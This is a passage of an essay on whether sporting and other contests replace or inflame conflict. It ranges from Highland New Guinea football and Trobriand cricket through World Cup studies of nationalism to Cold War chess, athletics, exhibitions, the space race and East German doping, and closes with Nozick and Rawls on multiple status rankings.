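Villagers also used the game to pursue disputes, a practice that *A Continuation of Warfare by Sportive Means* (Schwoerer, 2020) reconstructs from patrol reports and interviews with older people in Fore, Auyana and Tairora villages. The colonial court at Kainantu was more than a day's walk away. If a group believed that another had stolen its pigs or eloped with one of its women, it could challenge that group to a match. Each team usually fielded twelve men, replacing them as they tired, and a match usually lasted from morning until dusk. Players could not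 touch the ball with their hands, but they could kick and wrestle their opponents. Villages recruited skilled players from elsewhere and rewarded them with feasts, as they had once rewarded allies in war.

Fore and Tairora men told Schwoerer that a match could end only when the scores were level. The Fore kept count by tying a knot in a string for every goal they conceded and untying it when they equalized. Among the Gahuku-Gama, farther north, the anthropologist Kenneth Read saw the offending side start with one goal, which stood for the original wrong. The other side tried to equalize, and the elders eventually declared the scores level.

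The match let the injured group answer the insult in public, after which both sides could be friendly again. It did not settle who was right, and nobody paid compensation. A man from the Tairora village of Bibeori recalled that once they had fought on the field, "the anger we felt was gone." The fighting may have released their anger, or the anger may have ended because their honor had been restored.

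In January 1958 a match led to two days of fighting. Two young women from the village of Dosara, both engaged to men there, had become involved with two men from Bibeori, and Dosara issued a challenge. Bibeori then scored five goals in a row. The Dosara men accused their opponents of stealing their women and then refusing to let them score. A fistfight broke out, and both sides fetched bows and arrows they had hidden near the field. They fought again the next day. Seven people were wounded, and several men went to prison for three months.

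Auyana villages awarded disputed land, or a woman with several suitors, to the team that scored more goals. Schwoerer's informants said that people mostly accepted the result. But after one match over land, men from Avia, the losing village, ambushed the young winners from Amaira and beat them with sticks and stones.

These accounts come from people recalling matches about forty or fifty years later, and Schwoerer does not compare how often disputes turned violent with and without a match. But they show that villagers took football seriously as a way to respond to a wrong, and that a lopsided score could become a new grievance.

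### Protecting the loser

Cricket caused a similar problem in the Trobriand Islands, off the eastern tip of New Guinea, after missionaries introduced it in the early twentieth century. *Structure and Message in Trobriand cricket* (Leach, 2002) describes how local leaders took control of the games because European-style competition had caused too many quarrels and fights. The leaders let every man in a community play, as long as the sides were equal, and gave out food afterward. Players wore war dress, used magic once meant for battle and bowled as if throwing spears. The home team always won officially, which spared the hosts an insult, but everyone could still see who had played better.

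The Great Wars, football and Trobriand cricket all limited how far one side could humiliate the other. An Enga leader might lose his plumes but not his life, and a Fore team had a chance to equalize. These limits worked only while the people whose opinion mattered accepted them. Elders had to agree that a tied score satisfied honor, and a visiting cricket team had to care more about its display than about the official result.

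In moka, an exchange system around Mount Hagen in the Western Highlands, partners take turns taking the lead. Moka seems to have grown out of compensation payments between enemies, and it joins people from opposing clans. According to Wiessner and colleagues, each partner tries to return more than he received, whereas partners in the Tee did not. A man who falls behind in one round can therefore hope to go ahead in the next. The potlatch protected losers less, since a host could try to shame a rival with gifts too large to repay.

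### How much could enforcement explain?

Colonial force could explain almost all of the peace among the Kwakwaka'wakw, and most of it in the Eastern Highlands. Football arrived in the Highlands with the ban on war, and villages used it to settle disputes when fighting could have led to prison. The Auyana and Fore gave up war within a few years, but the Tairora area remained a trouble spot until the mid-1960s even though people there played football too. Schwoerer links the different speeds to how each people had fought, chosen leaders and made alliances before colonial rule. Football probably made the ban easier to live with by giving villages a quick way to answer an insult, but the matches are not evidence that it could have ended war without the ban.

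The Enga had a common interest in exchange, because a clan that attacked its neighbors could lose its own supply of pigs. This interest, rather than enforcement, explains why the Great Wars began and why the first three ended. It was enough to make some wars less deadly and to persuade people to abandon the tournaments, but not to end ordinary war.

The Enga also reduced the later gun wars without a new contest. In *Toward peace*, Wiessner and Pupu studied 501 recent wars and 129 customary court sessions. They found that war deaths fell sharply after people called on older leaders to adapt traditional ways of making peace. Average deaths per war fell from 19 in the early 1990s to five in 2006–10. In village courts, which the state authorized but barely supervised, local magistrates arranged compensation, usually in pigs. Wiessner attributes much of the decline to exhaustion, since the fighting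 had driven people off their land and they could see that it gained them nothing.

The peace has not been complete. *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?* (O'Regan, 2026) describes how a landslide in Enga in May 2024 forced survivors onto neighboring land, and the tribal violence that followed restricted aid deliveries. *IPATAS BACKS GUN AMNESTY IN ENGA PROVINCE* (Dumavi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Enga's governor was still urging people to take part in a national gun amnesty.

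## Does international sport calm or inflame relations between states?

In the Eastern Highlands, elders could declare a match tied once they judged that honor was satisfied. Nobody has that authority when two countries play each other. But Pierre de Coubertin, the French educator who founded the modern Olympic Games in the 1890s, thought international contests would serve peace. He believed people had to know one another before they could respect one another. In a speech in Paris in 1892, he urged countries to export their rowers, runners and fencers, calling this the free trade of the future and predicting that it would give the cause of peace a strong new ally.

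After the Soviet football club Dynamo Moscow toured Britain in late 1945, the English writer George Orwell took the opposite view in *The Sporting Spirit* (1945), calling sport an unfailing cause of ill will and serious sport "war minus the shooting." He had heard that two players came to blows during the match against Arsenal and that the Glasgow match was a free-for-all. The two sides also argued about whether Arsenal had fielded what was really a club team or an England team.

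Orwell argued that international sport inflames hostility because status is at stake. People on a village green can play for fun, he wrote, but their most savage instincts come out once they feel that losing will disgrace them and some larger group. He worried less about the players than about the spectators and the nations that treat kicking a ball as a test of national virtue.

His evidence was thin, mostly hearsay about two matches and his own memories of crowds in Burma, and one friendly match is enough to refute the word "unfailing." He also made a milder claim in the same essay. He thought that sending out a team of national champions made rivalry between nations worse, although he did not think sport was a main cause of it, because he saw big-scale sport as another effect of whatever had produced nationalism. Researchers can test this claim because it is about what usually happens.

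### Countries that barely qualified

Countries that play in football's World Cup differ from those that don't in wealth, population and much else that affects how often a country gets into conflicts, so comparing all the countries in each group would be misleading. The political scientist Andrew Bertoli avoided this problem with regression discontinuity, a method that applies where a cutoff determines who receives some treatment. The two groups may be very different far from the cutoff, but close to it luck largely determines who ends up on which side. If Switzerland qualifies for the World Cup with 15 points and Portugal misses out with 14, a single goal could have reversed their places. Any large difference in how such countries behave afterward is therefore probably an effect of going to the tournament.

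Between 1958 and 2010, 142 countries qualified for the World Cup or missed out on it by a margin of two points or fewer. Bertoli counted the militarized interstate disputes each country started, meaning occasions when a state explicitly threatens, displays or uses force against another. Political scientists count these disputes because full wars are too rare for most statistical tests.

The two groups had started similar numbers of disputes before the tournament and were alike in their politics, economies and populations. During the World Cup year, the countries that had barely qualified became much more aggressive. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

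The qualifiers' disputes were also more serious. The standard dataset grades each country's most hostile action from 1, a threat to use force, to 20, the start of a war. Over the two years after the World Cup, the median was 15 (seizing people or property) for the qualifiers and 11 (fortifying a border) for the non-qualifiers. The qualifiers were trying to change the status quo in 72 percent of the disputes they started, compared with 54 percent for the non-qualifiers.

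Bertoli repeated the test with 78 countries that had barely qualified for or barely missed regional championships, such as the European Championship and the Africa Cup of Nations, and again the countries that qualified became more aggressive. In the World Cup data, the effect was larger for countries that were not democracies. According to Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017), the result came mainly from countries where football was the favorite sport, and countries such as the United States showed no apparent change. That pattern makes it less likely that the result is an accident of how FIFA, football's governing body, runs qualification, since such an accident should not depend on football's popularity in a country.

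These results contradict Fukuyama's idea of the World Cup as an outlet for national striving. If it were one, the countries that took part should have started fewer disputes than those that did not. The results are also much better evidence about cause and effect than Sipes's comparison of twenty societies.

Militarized disputes are uncommon, so a few quarrelsome countries can strongly influence Bertoli's averages. The comparison also provides little evidence about Brazil, which qualifies every time. Bertoli infers that a surge of national feeling made governments more aggressive, but the dispute records don't measure nationalism. Governments might also have started disputes because they saw the public's excitement as an opportunity.

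Bertoli looked separately at countries that had played each other at the World Cup. Nine of these pairs had a dispute beforehand and 14 had one afterward, and the number of disputes rose from nine to 21. This part of the evidence is weaker because the numbers are small and there is no comparison group.

Matches may affect business too. Bertoli and George Yin studied trade between countries that met in the World Cup group stage, where FIFA assigns opponents partly by lot. Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018) reports that meeting there raised the chance that trade between two countries would fall by 12 percent, and by 17 percent when football was the most popular sport in both. Trade fell during the World Cup year for 43 percent of the football-loving pairs. Many of those falls would have happened without a match, and the finding covers how often trade fell, not by how much.

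### What victory does inside a country

The same tournaments can make a country more peaceful at home. Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2019, *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences*) combined the results of 69 official football matches with surveys of more than 37,000 people in 25 sub-Saharan African countries. Interviewers had asked people whether they would choose their nationality or their ethnic group if they had to pick one. Survey teams plan their schedules many months ahead, so whether someone answered just before or just after a match was close to random.

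In the 15 days after a victory, people were 5.3 percentage points less likely to put their ethnic group first, a fall of 37 percent, since only about 14 percent normally did so. Trust in people of other ethnic groups rose by 30 percent, although only one round of the survey had asked about it. Defeats had no measurable effect, and neither did victories in friendly matches. People did not become more optimistic about the economy or more favorable toward the president, so a good mood probably doesn't explain the change.

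Depetris-Chauvin and his colleagues then used a method much like Bertoli's to test whether violence fell after a country qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations. They compared 49 cases in which a country narrowly qualified with 60 in which it was still in contention before the last round of matches but missed out. Over the next six months, the qualifiers had about 9 percent fewer episodes of civil conflict. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 1 to 15 percent, so the true effect could be very small.

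Televised football in Chicago reduced crime only while people were watching it. This distraction does not explain the African result, which stayed almost the same when Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues left out the weeks of the tournament. They also checked whether football news had pushed reports of violence out of the papers. That probably doesn't explain the result either, because the deadliest events also became less frequent, and journalists would be unlikely to overlook an attack that killed dozens of people.

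Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues found that a win had a larger effect on ethnic identification when the team beat a traditional rival, and also when its players came from many ethnic groups. The first result suggests that a familiar opponent helps people feel united, as Mead had argued about war. The second suggests that people saw the team as an example of different groups succeeding together.

The African and worldwide results are compatible. Bertoli's regional test included the Africa Cup of Nations, so narrowly qualifying for a continental tournament may reduce fighting between groups inside a country while making its government more willing to threaten other countries. The evidence for the second effect in the African surveys is weak. After victories, dislike of having foreigners as neighbors rose by about 10 percent of its average, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from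 no change.

Bertoli does not conclude that FIFA should stop holding tournaments, because he thinks that peace within countries could outweigh the harm between them. He points to Ivory Coast, where the two sides suspended a civil war after the national team qualified for the 2006 World Cup. The two effects cannot simply be added together, because a militarized dispute may kill no one, while an episode of civil conflict may be anything from a riot to a massacre.

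### Who counts as part of the team

Not everyone accepts refugees and immigrants as part of the nation, so attitudes towards them after a match are a good test of whom people count as members. Rosenzweig and Zhou (2021), in *Team and Nation*, surveyed 2,647 people recruited through Facebook in Kenya and Tanzania before and after Kenya narrowly beat Tanzania at the 2019 Africa Cup of Nations, and compared how opinions changed in the two countries. Winning increased national pride and made people more willing to reserve resources for fellow citizens. It did not change their views on how refugees affect the economy, disease or crime, but it did make them view refugees' contribution to the country's diversity less favourably, and this effect lasted several days.

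Rosenzweig and Zhou also showed some respondents a message about the team's mix of players or about a shared African identity. These messages offset the hostility, and the one about African identity made people more willing to spend government money on refugees. The study covers only one match, so another event that affected only one of the two countries that week could have influenced the comparison.

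In Germany, attacks on immigrants increased after the national team lost. *Sports nationalism and xenophobia* (Pinto, 2024) compared the team's results from 2014 to 2018 with a daily record of these attacks, which included assaults, arson and graffiti. In his main model, Pinto estimates that there were about 30 percent more attacks than usual in the two days after a defeat and about 17 percent fewer after a win or draw. Drunken fans probably don't explain all of the increase, because Pinto excluded the day of the match and controlled for general crime using internet searches for the German word for police. When he compared only the five days before and after each match, the increase after defeats was smaller but still statistically significant. The decrease after wins was no longer significant in the most demanding version of that test.

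Mesut Özil, a German footballer from an immigrant family, won the World Cup in 2014 and complained after Germany's early exit in 2018 that he was German when the team won and an immigrant when it lost. *United in Victory, Divided in Defeat* (Fontanive and Thill, 2026) found signs of the same attitude across 33 European countries. After a defeat, people whose national team was more diverse viewed immigrants' contribution to their country less favorably. The difference was tiny, about 0.04 standard deviations between a team with no players of non-European origin and one made up entirely of them, and it faded within three to six days. It was smaller when a player of immigrant origin had scored.

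A victory turned Kenyans against refugees, while a defeat turned some Germans against immigrants. The most likely reason for the difference is that refugees had no visible part in Kenya's victory, whereas players with immigrant parents shared in Germany's victories and were easy to blame for its defeats. This explanation came after the results, and the two studies measured different things, so it needs its own test. It does fit the effect of the messages in Kenya, which changed opinions by changing whom people saw as on their side.

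An experiment in northern Iraq tested what happens when organizers put rival groups on the same team. In 2014, the extremist group ISIS had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes, and many believed their Muslim neighbors had helped. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Mousa recruited amateur Christian teams for two-month leagues and gave each team extra players, choosing at random whether these would be Muslims or fellow Christians.

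Six months after the leagues ended, Christians who had played alongside Muslims were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims. They were 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team again. Their behavior toward Muslim strangers hardly changed. Mousa gave every player a voucher for a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul and an invitation to a mixed social evening, but those from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or attend.

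These gains came from cooperating with Muslim teammates. Mousa notes earlier research showing that competitive contact can worsen prejudice, and almost all contact in a match between national teams is competitive. Few of the spectators ever meet anyone from the other country. Coubertin's view may therefore hold for some of the athletes but not for the millions who watch them.

In these studies, a contest brings together people on the same side and makes them more aware of who is on the other. Its effect on a rivalry depends on whether the rivals are teammates or opponents. One of Bertoli's proposals would make neighboring countries teammates by having them enter a joint team. Governments that want prestige for their own country would have little reason to agree.

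### The 1969 war and the table-tennis visit

The best-known example supporting Orwell's view is the war between El Salvador and Honduras in July 1969, which came a month after riots accompanied their qualifying matches for the 1970 World Cup. World Soccer Talk's *World Cup can bring fractured nations together* (2018) gives the usual account, in which the rioting led to the war. But the two governments already had serious reasons to quarrel. As many as 300,000 Salvadorans had settled in Honduras, many on land they did not own, and the Honduran government had begun evicting them under a land reform. The countries also disputed their border.

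The matches inflamed this dispute and may have affected when the war began, but they can't explain why the political conflict lasted so long. The fighting ended within days, but the governments did not sign a peace treaty until 1980, and the International Court of Justice settled most of the remaining border questions only in 1992. El Salvador invaded even though it had won the deciding match, so victory on the field did not satisfy its wish for standing.

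The best-known example supporting Coubertin comes from table tennis. In April 1971 the American team, at the world championships in Japan, received an unexpected invitation to visit China. The United States had no diplomatic relations with the communist government there, but President Richard Nixon traveled to Beijing the following February. Cha and Lim (2026) argue in *The 2026 World Cup* that the players' visit could not have led to Nixon's without the secret talks already under way between the two governments. The players' visit helped because Americans reacted warmly to it, which suggested to Nixon that voters would accept a change of policy.

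The tour let each government signal interest in better relations without committing itself to anything. The score hardly mattered, because the Americans were amateurs and nobody expected them to beat the Chinese champions. Orwell had recommended much the same arrangement in 1945, advising that if Britain had to send a football team to the Soviet Union, it should send a second-rate one that was sure to lose and could not claim to represent the country.

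American and Iranian wrestlers have also competed in friendly matches. Cha and Lim say these exhibitions produced some goodwill but did not resolve the governments' disputes. They conclude that sport can help a peace effort only when quiet diplomacy has already begun and the leaders want it to succeed.

### The Olympic truce and the 2026 World Cup

The Olympic movement tries to stop wars more directly, by asking countries to suspend fighting from a week before the Games until a week after them. This truce is modelled on an ancient Greek one, but *The Olympic Truce*, a historical study, traces the modern version to 1992, when the International Olympic Committee issued its first call four days before the Barcelona Games. The UN General Assembly first endorsed the idea in October 1993.

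Governments readily vote for the Olympic Truce. The Truce Foundation, a campaign group, records that 190 countries co-sponsored the resolution for the 2004 Athens Games, yet fighting continued that August in Iraq, Darfur and Chechnya. Arab News' *Olympic organizers invoke an ancient pledge* notes that Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine during the 2022 truce period. In January 2026 campaigners launched an online index to track violations, and Envoy's *As the Olympic Truce Is Broken Again* describes how the pledge failed again that winter.

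Lists of violations show that the Olympic truce does not stop wars, but not whether it reduces the fighting a little. PBS reports that researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 active armed conflicts in 2024, the most in their records, so some war will be going on during any Games. A better test would compare the number of attacks during the truce weeks with the same weeks in years without Games. Organizers set the dates years in advance, so the timing should have little to do with how any particular war is going. Research on the truce has mostly looked for individual cases of success, with mixed results.

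The World Cup seldom brings enemies together. Cha and Lim counted the possible pairings at all 23 tournaments from 1930 to 2026 and found that pairs of countries in active conflict with each other never made up more than about 1.1 percent. Bans explain part of the low figure, since FIFA kept Russia out of the 2026 tournament. Before 2026, countries in active conflict had played each other only four times. When the United States played Iran in 1998, the Iranians gave their opponents white roses and the teams posed for a joint photograph. Argentina's match against England in 1986, four years after the Falklands War, began an intense rivalry.

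The 2026 World Cup, which the United States hosted with Canada and Mexico, had 48 teams and four pairs of adversaries, more than any before it. Iran was in three of the pairs and was at war with the United States when the tournament opened in June. The draw put the two teams in each pair in different groups. Even so, Iran's football federation complained before the first match that FIFA had withdrawn its allocation of fan tickets and that the United States had canceled some of its officials' visas. Bertoli's test can't include this tournament until the summer of 2028, because he followed countries for two years after each World Cup.

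## What did Cold War contests in chess, athletics and science achieve?

From the 1950s to the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union sought out chances to compete in athletics, chess, music and exhibitions. By the mid-1950s the division of Europe was largely settled, and both governments had nuclear weapons, so neither could attack the other without risking its own destruction. They continued to compete for influence in Asia and Africa, where European empires were breaking up. Edelman and Young describe in *Explaining Cold War Sport* how each side wanted the new governments there to support it and copy its system.

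Anyone could see who had launched the first satellite or won more gold medals, while a minister in a new state could not test whether communism or capitalism would make the country richer in thirty years. Admiration might bring allies, trade and votes at the United Nations, so the American and Soviet governments were willing to pay for it. To measure it, American officials polled western Europeans after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. In Britain, 78 percent thought the Soviets were ahead in space and 7 percent thought the Americans were.

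The US government sent African American jazz musicians on tour to improve its reputation abroad on race. According to Edelman and Young, the tours failed to change opinion in the newly independent states because of what the musicians said about American racism.

### Fischer against Spassky

Soviet players had held the world chess title for 24 years when the American Bobby Fischer challenged Boris Spassky in Reykjavik in the summer of 1972. Fischer hesitated to play, demanding a share of the television rights and a larger prize. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, phoned Fischer and told him to "go over there and beat the Russians," according to Unredacted's *Henry Kissinger Jokes About Making a Pawn of Bobby Fischer* (2013), which draws on declassified phone calls. Kissinger made the call while entertaining the Soviet ambassador and his wife in California. Unredacted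 credits the call with changing Fischer's mind, but a British financier doubled the prize money at about the same time.

Soviet intelligence officers also went to Reykjavik, although Unredacted's *Bobby Fischer, the CIA and the KGB* (2011) reports that many details of what they did there remain unsubstantiated. Fischer won the match by 12½ points to 8½. About 50 million people watched on television, according to Briefly's *The Cold War on a chessboard 50 years ago*.

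Fischer never defended his title, and the Soviet Union regained it by default in 1975, when it passed to Anatoly Karpov. The title carried less prestige without a win over Fischer, and many people doubted that Karpov was the real champion. According to the Wilson Center's *Cold War on the Chessboard*, which uses Soviet party archives, Karpov wrote to the head of Soviet sport in 1976 to try to arrange a match with Fischer.

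The match did not cause the improvement in US-Soviet relations in the early 1970s. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed the first limits on their long-range nuclear missiles in May, several weeks before the first game. That November, Kissinger advised Nixon not to invite Spassky to the United States, because of rumors that he might defect. Spassky later moved to France, and Fischer became a bitter critic of American foreign policy.

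### Track meets and medal tables

American and Soviet athletics officials negotiated for several years before their teams first met in Moscow in July 1958, according to Dunaway's *The "Match of Champions"*. They agreed to score the men's and women's events separately, but Sports Illustrated's *An Explosion That Spluttered* (1958) reported that the stadium's scoreboards showed a combined total. The American men won 126 to 109 and the Soviet women won 63 to 44, so the Soviet Union could claim an overall victory of 172 to 170 while the Americans celebrated the men's result. Radio Moscow stopped its coverage on the first afternoon, after Soviet athletes won none of the first three events.

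The meets continued, with interruptions, until 1985. Stanford University hosted the 1962 meet, and 81,000 people watched the second day, according to an article by the historian Joseph Turrini quoted in Track Superfan's *USA-USSR Dual Meets* (2007). The idea came from Stanford, though the State Department had to approve the event. Stanford Magazine's *Cold War, Warm Welcome* explains that the athletics department was $100,000 in debt and expected the Russians to draw a paying crowd.

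The Soviet Union first entered the Olympics in 1952, and newspapers used the medal count as a running comparison of the two systems. Defections were another way to embarrass an opponent. Thirty-eight Hungarian athletes and officials defected after the 1956 Melbourne Games, held weeks after Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and most of them went to the United States. Edelman and Young report the historian Toby Rider's finding that Sports Illustrated organized the defections and the CIA paid for the operation, which the magazine still denies.

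### A pianist, an exhibition and the Moon

In April 1958, six months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, a 23-year-old Texan pianist named Van Cliburn won the first International Tchaikovsky Competition in Moscow. New York gave him a ticker-tape parade. *From the National Recording Registry* (Isacoff, 2022) says that the organizers had planned for a Soviet winner, but that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev felt obliged to consent to Cliburn's victory because the audience was so enthusiastic about him.

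Using Soviet archives, the historian Kiril Tomoff reached a different conclusion. According to the summary in Stefaniak's *Classical Music and the Cold War* (2017), Tomoff found that Cliburn's victory caused the jurors no anxiety and was not unwelcome to officials. Some of them were embarrassed instead by how thoroughly Soviet players had dominated the violin contest. An American winner made the competition look fair, so both countries gained prestige from the same result.

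Their governments did not become more trusting. State Department officials wondered whether Soviet agents had approached Cliburn, and the FBI kept a file on him. Stefaniak, reviewing a biography whose subtitle credits Cliburn with transforming the Cold War, found no compelling evidence in it that the pianist had any concrete effect on world events.

The American and Soviet governments agreed in January 1958 to exchange artists, scholars and exhibitions. The following year the Soviet Union put on an exhibition in New York, and 2.7 million people visited an American one in Moscow, where they saw cars, kitchens, fashion shows and modern art. The American organizers said publicly that they wanted to increase understanding. *Hosting in the Heart of Moscow* (Cucuz, 2026) uses their records to show that they also aimed to undermine the Soviet regime by making visitors want what Americans had. Cucuz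 argues that the exhibition helped to start a "living standards war" that intensified the rivalry.

In *American Art in Moscow 1959 and the Cold War*, Reid thinks later writers exaggerate when they credit the exhibition with helping to bring down the Soviet Union. The visitors' comments she studied were largely hostile to the art, and several earlier shows had already introduced Muscovites to modern painting.

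The race to the Moon was by far the most expensive of these contests, and the least separate from the arms race. Sputnik went up on a rocket Soviet engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead. American commanders also linked the two technologies early. Hall's *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* quotes the head of the Army Air Forces predicting both long-range missiles and spaceships in 1945. President Kennedy told NASA's administrator in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and that only the hope of beating the Soviets justified the cost, which came to about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The landings added little to the arsenal, because the final Moon rocket was larger than any missile needed to be and the newer American missiles used a different kind of fuel. But a big rocket impressed foreigners partly because they assumed its owner could also build powerful missiles. The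 United States deployed about a thousand long-range missiles during the same decade.

### What the contests cost

East Germany, a Soviet ally with about 17 million people, finished among the top three countries at every Summer Olympics it entered from 1972 on. In 1976 it won more gold medals than the United States. Much of this success came from performance-enhancing drugs.

East Germany's government adopted a secret doping program, State Plan 14.25, in 1974. *Gesetzgeberischer Handlungsbedarf zur besseren Unterstützung der Opfer des systematischen Zwangsdopings* (2026), a report to the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), estimates that coaches and doctors gave drugs, mainly anabolic steroids, to between 10,000 and 15,000 athletes by 1989. Most did not know what they were taking or what it might do to them. Researchers in Rostock studied athletes who had been doped as minors. They had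 received their first dose at an average age of about 13 and had taken the drugs for about four years. Of this group, 98 percent had suffered from at least one mental disorder during their lives, compared with 43 percent of the general population. The worst affected may have been more willing to take part, and some also described violence by coaches, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference. Since 2002, Germany has paid about €10,500 each to 1,643 former athletes.

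Rivalry inside the country made matters worse. Edelman and Young describe how the army's and the police's sports organizations competed for athletes and doctors, and clubs ignored the official limits on doses. The secret police kept watch on all of this. Humanistische Union's *Staatliches Zwangsdoping mit System* estimates that about a tenth of East German Olympians were informers in 1972 and a quarter in 1984. A sporting contest may seriously harm the people a government uses to win it, even if it does no harm to the rival state.

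As the Olympics became more prestigious, the threat of a boycott became more useful. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, seven months before Moscow was due to host the Games, and President Jimmy Carter led a boycott. Only 80 teams came, the fewest since 1956, but Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. In 1984 the Soviet Union and about a dozen allies boycotted the Games in Los Angeles. Edelman and Young think it plausible that these countries would have taken part if Brezhnev, who loved sport, had not died in 1982.

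Soares (2007) describes earlier boycotts of the ice hockey world championships, in 1957 over the invasion of Hungary and in 1962 over the Berlin Wall. Games between the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia turned bitter after Soviet tanks entered Prague in 1968.

### Did the contests replace anything?

If the contests had replaced more dangerous competition, there should be some sign of it in the period's crises, arsenals or wars.

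| Contest | Shortly before | Shortly after |
|---|---|---|
| Cliburn's win and the first track meet, 1958 | Exchange agreement, January 1958 | Soviet ultimatum over West Berlin, November 1958 |
| National exhibitions, summer 1959 | Agreement to exchange exhibitions, September 1958 | Soviet forces shoot down an American spy plane, May 1960 |
| Stanford track meet, July 1962 | Berlin Wall, August 1961 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 |
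| Fischer against Spassky, summer 1972 | First limits on long-range missiles, May 1972 | US forces go on nuclear alert during a Middle East war, October 1973 |

The contests went on in good years and bad, and there is no sign that relations regularly improved after them. Some did take place around the time of diplomatic progress. Khrushchev toured the United States in September 1959, soon after the Moscow exhibition closed, and the 1963 track meet took place in Moscow while negotiators there were finishing a treaty to ban nuclear tests above ground.

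Nuclear arsenals grew despite these contests. The United States had about 7,000 nuclear warheads in 1958 and about 31,000 in 1967, according to the government's declassified count. The Soviet stockpile grew until the mid-1980s. American military spending rose for the wars in Korea and Vietnam and again in the 1980s, and it is hard to find a year in which a sporting or scientific contest held it down. Even the Moon program, which took 2.2 percent of the federal budget at its peak, did not stop the missile program.

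The two powers also armed opposing sides in other people's wars. Edelman and Young put the deaths in these proxy wars in the tens of millions, in many of the regions the contests were meant to impress. In 1975, the year American and Soviet crews docked in orbit on the Apollo-Soyuz mission, Cuban troops with Soviet weapons joined a civil war in Angola against groups that Washington supported. The invasion of Afghanistan is even harder to reconcile with the idea that contests substitute for war. Soviet sports officials had wanted to host the Olympics since the mid-1950s, and their government invaded shortly before they were due to do so.

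Nuclear deterrence explains more simply than contests do why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. Each government knew that a war could destroy its own country. Deterrence also explains why the superpowers still supported wars in places where they thought the risk of escalation was lower. If contests had drained or satisfied the rivalry, they should have reduced both kinds of war. Deterrence has doubters, including the political scientist John Mueller, but he argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons, which doesn't support the case for contests either.

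The contests may have been a result of the peace between the superpowers and done little to cause it. British warships made raiding riskier for the Kwakwaka'wakw while their potlatches were growing, and nuclear weapons may likewise have pushed the superpowers toward rivalries they could safely lose. Nobody can rule out a small calming effect from the contests, since there was no similar pair of superpowers without them for comparison.

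### Keeping in touch

Several historians claim more modestly that the contests gave people on the two sides reasons to meet. At the 1963 track meet, Elvira Ozolina, the world's best woman javelin thrower, advised an American opponent on her technique, according to Sports Illustrated's *They Could Be Good If They Tried* (1963). Isacoff thinks Cliburn's win gave new energy to cultural exchanges that had just begun.

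Gu, Yu and colleagues (2024) go further in *Analysis of international political signaling and interpretation of the significance*, arguing that the talks about the track meets carried political signals and helped produce the exchange agreement of January 1958. This is possible, because the talks had started years earlier, but the thaw after Stalin's death in 1953 could have led to both the talks and the agreement. Feifer, who worked as a guide at the Moscow exhibition, believed that the relaxation between the two governments had made the exhibition possible.

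The scholarly exchanges were less spectacular than the contests, but they continued through years when relations were very bad. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* reports that the two governments needed three months to negotiate the first agreement and only two weeks for the second, in November 1959. In March 1962, seven months after the Berlin Wall went up, they signed a third that enlarged the program by almost 15 percent and let senior scholars take part. That same month, Soviet hockey players stayed away from the world championships in Colorado. In 1966 the Soviet team also pulled out of a track meet in Los Angeles to protest the Vietnam War. Millions of people see the protest when a government withdraws a national team, but few would notice if it called home a visiting historian.

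## Can more rankings let more people win?

Both sides could claim victory at the 1958 track meet in Moscow because it had more than one score. Several philosophers and economists have asked whether a society could likewise satisfy more people's wish for status by giving them more rankings in which to come first.

### When people weigh the scales differently

The American philosopher Robert Nozick took up this question in chapter 8 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else sinks only one. The man thinks he is very good at it until Jerry West, a professional star, comes along. Nozick argued that people judge how well they do something by how well others do it, so an ability that everyone has gives nobody much self-esteem. Few Americans, for example, feel proud of being able to read.

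He therefore doubted that equalizing wealth would do much to reduce envy. People with equal incomes would compare their looks, intelligence or athletic ability instead, and with fewer scales left, more people might do badly on every one. He preferred a society whose members disagree about which scales matter. People could then care most about what they do well, and would have a fair chance of finding others who care about it too.

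Suppose A and B compete on two rankings. The winner of each scores +1 and the loser −1. A wins ranking 1 and B wins ranking 2. Each person's satisfaction is a weighted average of their two scores.

| Weights | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give each ranking 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each gives 0.8 to the ranking they won | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give 0.8 to ranking 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

If everyone weights the rankings the same way, their overall scores add up to zero. Suppose both people give ranking 1 a weight of *w* and ranking 2 a weight of 1 − *w*. Then A gets *w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1 and B gets 1 − 2*w*, which cancel out. The same is true with more people and more rankings, as long as the scores on each ranking add up to zero. So adding rankings doesn't raise the total by itself. The gain comes from people giving extra weight to the rankings on which they do well, which is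 hard if they all want the respect of the same audience, because that audience decides what counts.

Some people gain nothing even when audiences differ. Suppose a third person, C, joins A and B, and each ranking awards +1 for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third. A and B each win one ranking and come second in the other, so each can reach 0.8 by putting 80% of the weight on the ranking they won. C is last in both and scores −1 whatever the weights. Nozick considered telling someone in C's position how much they had achieved given where they started, but he saw that this only adds another ranking.

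In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) relied on people comparing themselves with fewer others. He thought self-respect requires at least one community whose members value what a person does, and he expected a just society to have many such associations. Since people mostly compare themselves with others in their own group, differences between groups would hurt less. Rawls also thought that equal citizenship would give everyone a public standing that did not depend on any ranking. However, members of these associations could still think less of themselves after seeing better performers elsewhere, as Nozick's basketball player did when Jerry West visited, and television makes such comparisons possible without a visit.

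### The price of a high place

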